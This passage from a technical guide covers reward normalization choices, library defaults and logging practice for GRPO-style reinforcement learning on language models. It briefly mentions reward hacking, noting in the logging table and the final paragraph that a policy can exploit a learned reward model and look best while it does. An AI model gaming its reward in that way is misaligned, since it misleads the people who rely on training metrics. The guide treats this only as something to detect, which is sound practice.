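| 0/1 checker, prompts of mixed difficulty | Subtract the group mean or use leave-one-out. Leave out σ to maximize the average success rate, or keep it to give hard and easy prompts more weight. | With four or more responses per prompt, σ changes the objective. | Strong for the change in objective. Weak for any gain in accuracy, since repeated runs differ little and disagree about the order. |
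| Several rewards added together | Put each reward on a fixed scale, add them, subtract the group mean and leave out σ. Filter silent groups by correctness. | A small bonus stays small even when every attempt fails. | Strong that σ can cause collapse with small shaping rewards. Weak on how to weight the rewards. |

Someone in the first situation should consider moving to the second by sampling four responses to each of a quarter as many prompts. This uses the same total number of responses and needs no value network. Sampling only two responses per prompt is riskier, because one other response gives a poor estimate of the mean reward.

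In the third situation, developers who have already removed very easy and very hard prompts can keep their library's default without losing much.

The loss also needs a rule for handling response length in all four situations. Dividing by a constant, or by the total number of tokens in the batch, avoids the length bias of GRPO's rule, although GRPO's rule did better on CountDown. If a run becomes unstable with a constant divisor, it makes sense to check the responses that hit the length limit before going back to GRPO's rule.

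### What to log

Most wrong choices show up in the training logs before they show up in benchmark results. The middle column gives the worked batch's values where they exist.

| Quantity | Worked batch | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores between prompts | 10.67 | If this is much larger than the variance within prompts, a batch-mean baseline adds a lot of noise. |
| Variance of scores within prompts | 0.50 | A steady fall means that responses to the same prompt are scoring more alike. |
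| Share of silent groups | 1 of 3 | A rise means that more of the generated responses contribute no gradient. |
| Root-mean-square advantage, by success rate | With σ: 1 for A and B. With 0.71: 1.73 for A, 0.10 for B. | A large value at one difficulty level means that those prompts have a large influence on the update. |
| Smallest nonzero σ | 0.071 | If it is below the typical scoring error, dividing by σ amplifies noise. |
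| Effective β (β times the divisor) | 0.0035 to 0.061 with σ | Drift means that the KL penalty is changing although its setting is not. |
| KL divergence from the reference model | | A fast rise without better held-out results suggests reward hacking. |
| Length of correct and wrong answers, separately | | Growth only among wrong answers suggests a length bias in the loss. |

For scores from a reward model, the advantages have to be sorted by mean score or by prompt instead of by success rate.

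Silent groups need two counts, one for groups that are entirely correct and one for groups that are entirely wrong. If more groups are entirely correct, the prompts have become too easy. If more are entirely wrong, the prompts may be too hard, or the checker may be failing to find the answers. When rewards stay at zero, Verma (2026) recommends first checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts answers and the format reward, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs.

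With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the smallest nonzero σ is 0.33, or 0.35 if the code puts G − 1 in the denominator. A smaller value means that the reward includes another term, such as a length penalty or a format bonus. Dividing by σ also limits the largest advantage to √(G − 1), about 2.65 here, so a value of 5 means the code must be computing σ over the wrong set of numbers.

Answer lengths are best compared within mixed groups, because hard prompts often get longer responses and more wrong answers. Across prompts, wrong answers would therefore be longer on average even without any bias in the loss.

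TRL's standard logs cover only part of this list. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* guide, the logged `reward_std` is computed over the full batch. For the worked batch it would be 3.49, almost all of it from the offsets. TRL reports response lengths without separating correct from wrong answers, and it logs the KL divergence only if β is nonzero. The default β is zero.

The meaning of `frac_reward_zero_std` also depends on the settings. It normally gives the share of responses in silent groups, which is a third for the worked batch. But the code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* checks whether the standard deviation it has just computed is zero. With batch scaling, that is the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the metric is 0 even when some groups are silent. The same happens with TRL's option for normalizing several rewards separately.

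### Library defaults

These defaults change often. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced version 1.0 on March 31, 2026, and the TRL settings below come from the development version when 1.6.0 was the latest stable release. All three libraries in the table divide by σ by default when they run GRPO.

| Library | Option and default | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, development version after 1.6.0 | `scale_rewards="group"` | `"batch"`, `"none"` |
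| verl, current source code | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=True` | `False` |
| ms-swift 4.4 | `--scale_rewards group` | `batch`, `none` |

TRL's other defaults differ from the original GRPO. It samples eight responses per prompt, sets β to 0 and uses `loss_type="dapo"`, which divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch. A default run keeps GRPO's σ but drops its length rule and KL penalty. Setting `loss_type` to `"dr_grpo"` divides by the maximum response length instead. Setting it to `"bnpo"` divides by the number of tokens on each device, which matches GRPO's length rule when each device holds one response. With several rewards, TRL sums them before normalizing by default, while `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` normalizes each reward before summing, as GDPO does.

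In verl, `adv_estimator` selects the baseline, with values such as `grpo`, `rloo`, `remax`, `reinforce_plus_plus_baseline` and `gdpo`. newfacade, a set of personal notes on verl, gives the defaults as `gae` and a loss averaged over all tokens. For version 0.5, verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three changes needed to switch from GRPO to Dr. GRPO: turning off the division by σ, turning off the KL loss and setting `loss_agg_mode` to `seq-mean-token-sum-norm`. Turning off only the division by σ leaves the loss's handling of response length unchanged.

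OpenRLHF offers PPO, REINFORCE++, REINFORCE++ with baseline, RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO through `--algo.advantage.estimator`. The third-party guide *Algorithm Comparison* gives their values, in that order, as `gae`, `reinforce`, `reinforce_baseline`, `rloo`, `group_norm` and `dr_grpo`, but uses an older name for the option. Scripts from earlier releases need rewriting because the library no longer accepts its old flags, including `--normalize_reward`, which *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used to turn on reward normalization for PPO.

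In ms-swift, a training library from the ModelScope project, `--advantage_estimator` defaults to `grpo`. ms-swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* explains that `rloo` also moves the KL penalty from the loss into the reward by default, so switching to `rloo` changes both the baseline and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

The divisor used for "batch" scaling varies between implementations. TRL's batch option subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the raw scores, which is 3.49 in the worked batch. ms-swift does the same under `grpo`, but its `reinforce_plus_plus` estimator, based on the method of Hu and colleagues, divides by the standard deviation of the centered scores. A's best answer gets an advantage of 0.57 with the first divisor and about 2.7 with the second.

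Dividing by the standard deviation of the raw scores makes the advantages depend on the prompts' offsets. Adding 12 to all four scores for prompt C doesn't change any preference, and C's advantages stay at zero. But the raw standard deviation rises from 3.49 to 6.86, so the advantages for A and B fall by about half. The standard deviation of the centered scores doesn't change, which makes it the better choice for a reward model.

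Algorithm names don't reliably identify the normalization either. In the configuration table of AReaL, another training library, GRPO normalizes advantages with the mean and standard deviation of the batch, whereas DeepSeekMath's formula uses those of the group.

### Testing the code with the worked batch

The safest way to find out what a library computes is to pass it the twelve scores and compare the advantages with the table. TRL and verl put G − 1 in the denominator of σ, so the best answers to A and B should get 1.41 and 1.22 instead of 1.63 and 1.41. This difference is harmless because it scales the advantages in every group of four by the same factor, but other discrepancies are not harmless.

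Misordered responses are a common source of error. The leave-one-out code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* reshapes a flat list of rewards into one row per group, which only works if responses to the same prompt are adjacent. TRL reshapes its rewards the same way. If the list instead cycles through prompts A, B and C, the first row contains 7, −2.9, 1 and 5. B's best answer then gets a centered advantage of −5.4 instead of +0.1, and the code raises no error.

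Groups that have lost responses are another case to test. If only one response to a prompt remains, verl's GRPO code uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the raw score becomes the advantage. A lone response to prompt B would get an advantage of about −3 whether or not it was good. Dropping single-response groups is safer.

Whitening over tokens can also give silent groups a gradient. verl's code for REINFORCE++ with baseline subtracts the group mean, copies the result to every token of the response and then whitens over all tokens in the batch, so long responses count for more in the mean. If A's best response has 400 tokens and each of the others has 100, the mean over tokens is 0.4 instead of 0. After whitening, all four responses to C get −0.39, and even B's best response gets −0.29. This shift averages out in a large batch with equal token weights but adds noise to small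 batches.

### Running a fair comparison

Switching from one trainer to another usually changes several settings at once. A copy of TRL's documentation hosted by Mintlify lists a default group size of 2 and KL coefficient β = 0.05 for the RLOO trainer, compared with a group size of 8 and β = 0 for GRPO. Comparing the two trainers at their defaults therefore mixes the effects of the group size and the KL penalty with those of the baseline and the divisor.

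The same caution applies to published results. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses two non-default settings, 16 responses per prompt and β = 0.001, to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards.

Testing σ alone means changing only the divisor and keeping the prompts, group size, baseline, length rule and filter the same. Testing the length rule as well requires four combinations, with and without σ under both the old and the new length rule. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO covers only two of them.

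If the KL penalty is in the loss, removing a divisor s means β must also be multiplied by s to keep the same balance, so β = 0.05 with a divisor of 0.71 becomes 0.035 without it. Because σ varies by prompt, no single β restores the balance on every prompt when σ is the divisor. The cleanest test is therefore to set β to zero, where training remains stable without the penalty.

Every option also needs its own learning rate. Trying five values, each about three times the last, is a reasonable start. Gradient clipping can interfere with Adam's adjustment for scale. TRL limits the gradient norm to 1.0 by default, so doubling the advantages turns a gradient of norm 0.8, which is under the limit, into one of norm 1.6, which is scaled down to 1.0. Because clipping shrinks the largest updates of the option with larger advantages, the logs should include the gradient norm before clipping and how often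 clipping occurs.

Running each option again with new seeds after choosing the learning rates avoids favoring one that had a lucky run in the search. Three seeds per option are rarely enough to confirm a lead of 1 point. Giving all options the same prompts in the same order for each seed can reduce the noise, provided the options are compared seed by seed.

The evaluation set has to be large enough too. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one score is about 8 points with 36 problems and 2 points with 500. Repeated attempts at the same few problems don't solve this, because the problems are still a small sample.

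The stopping point should be fixed in advance or chosen on validation problems that don't count toward the final score. If one option replaces groups whose rewards are all equal and another doesn't, the two should be compared at equal numbers of generated responses, not training steps, because replacing groups requires generating extra responses. With a learned reward model, the policies should also be compared at the same KL divergence from the reference model, using human judgments or a different scorer. Otherwise the option that exploits the reward model fastest can look like the best one.
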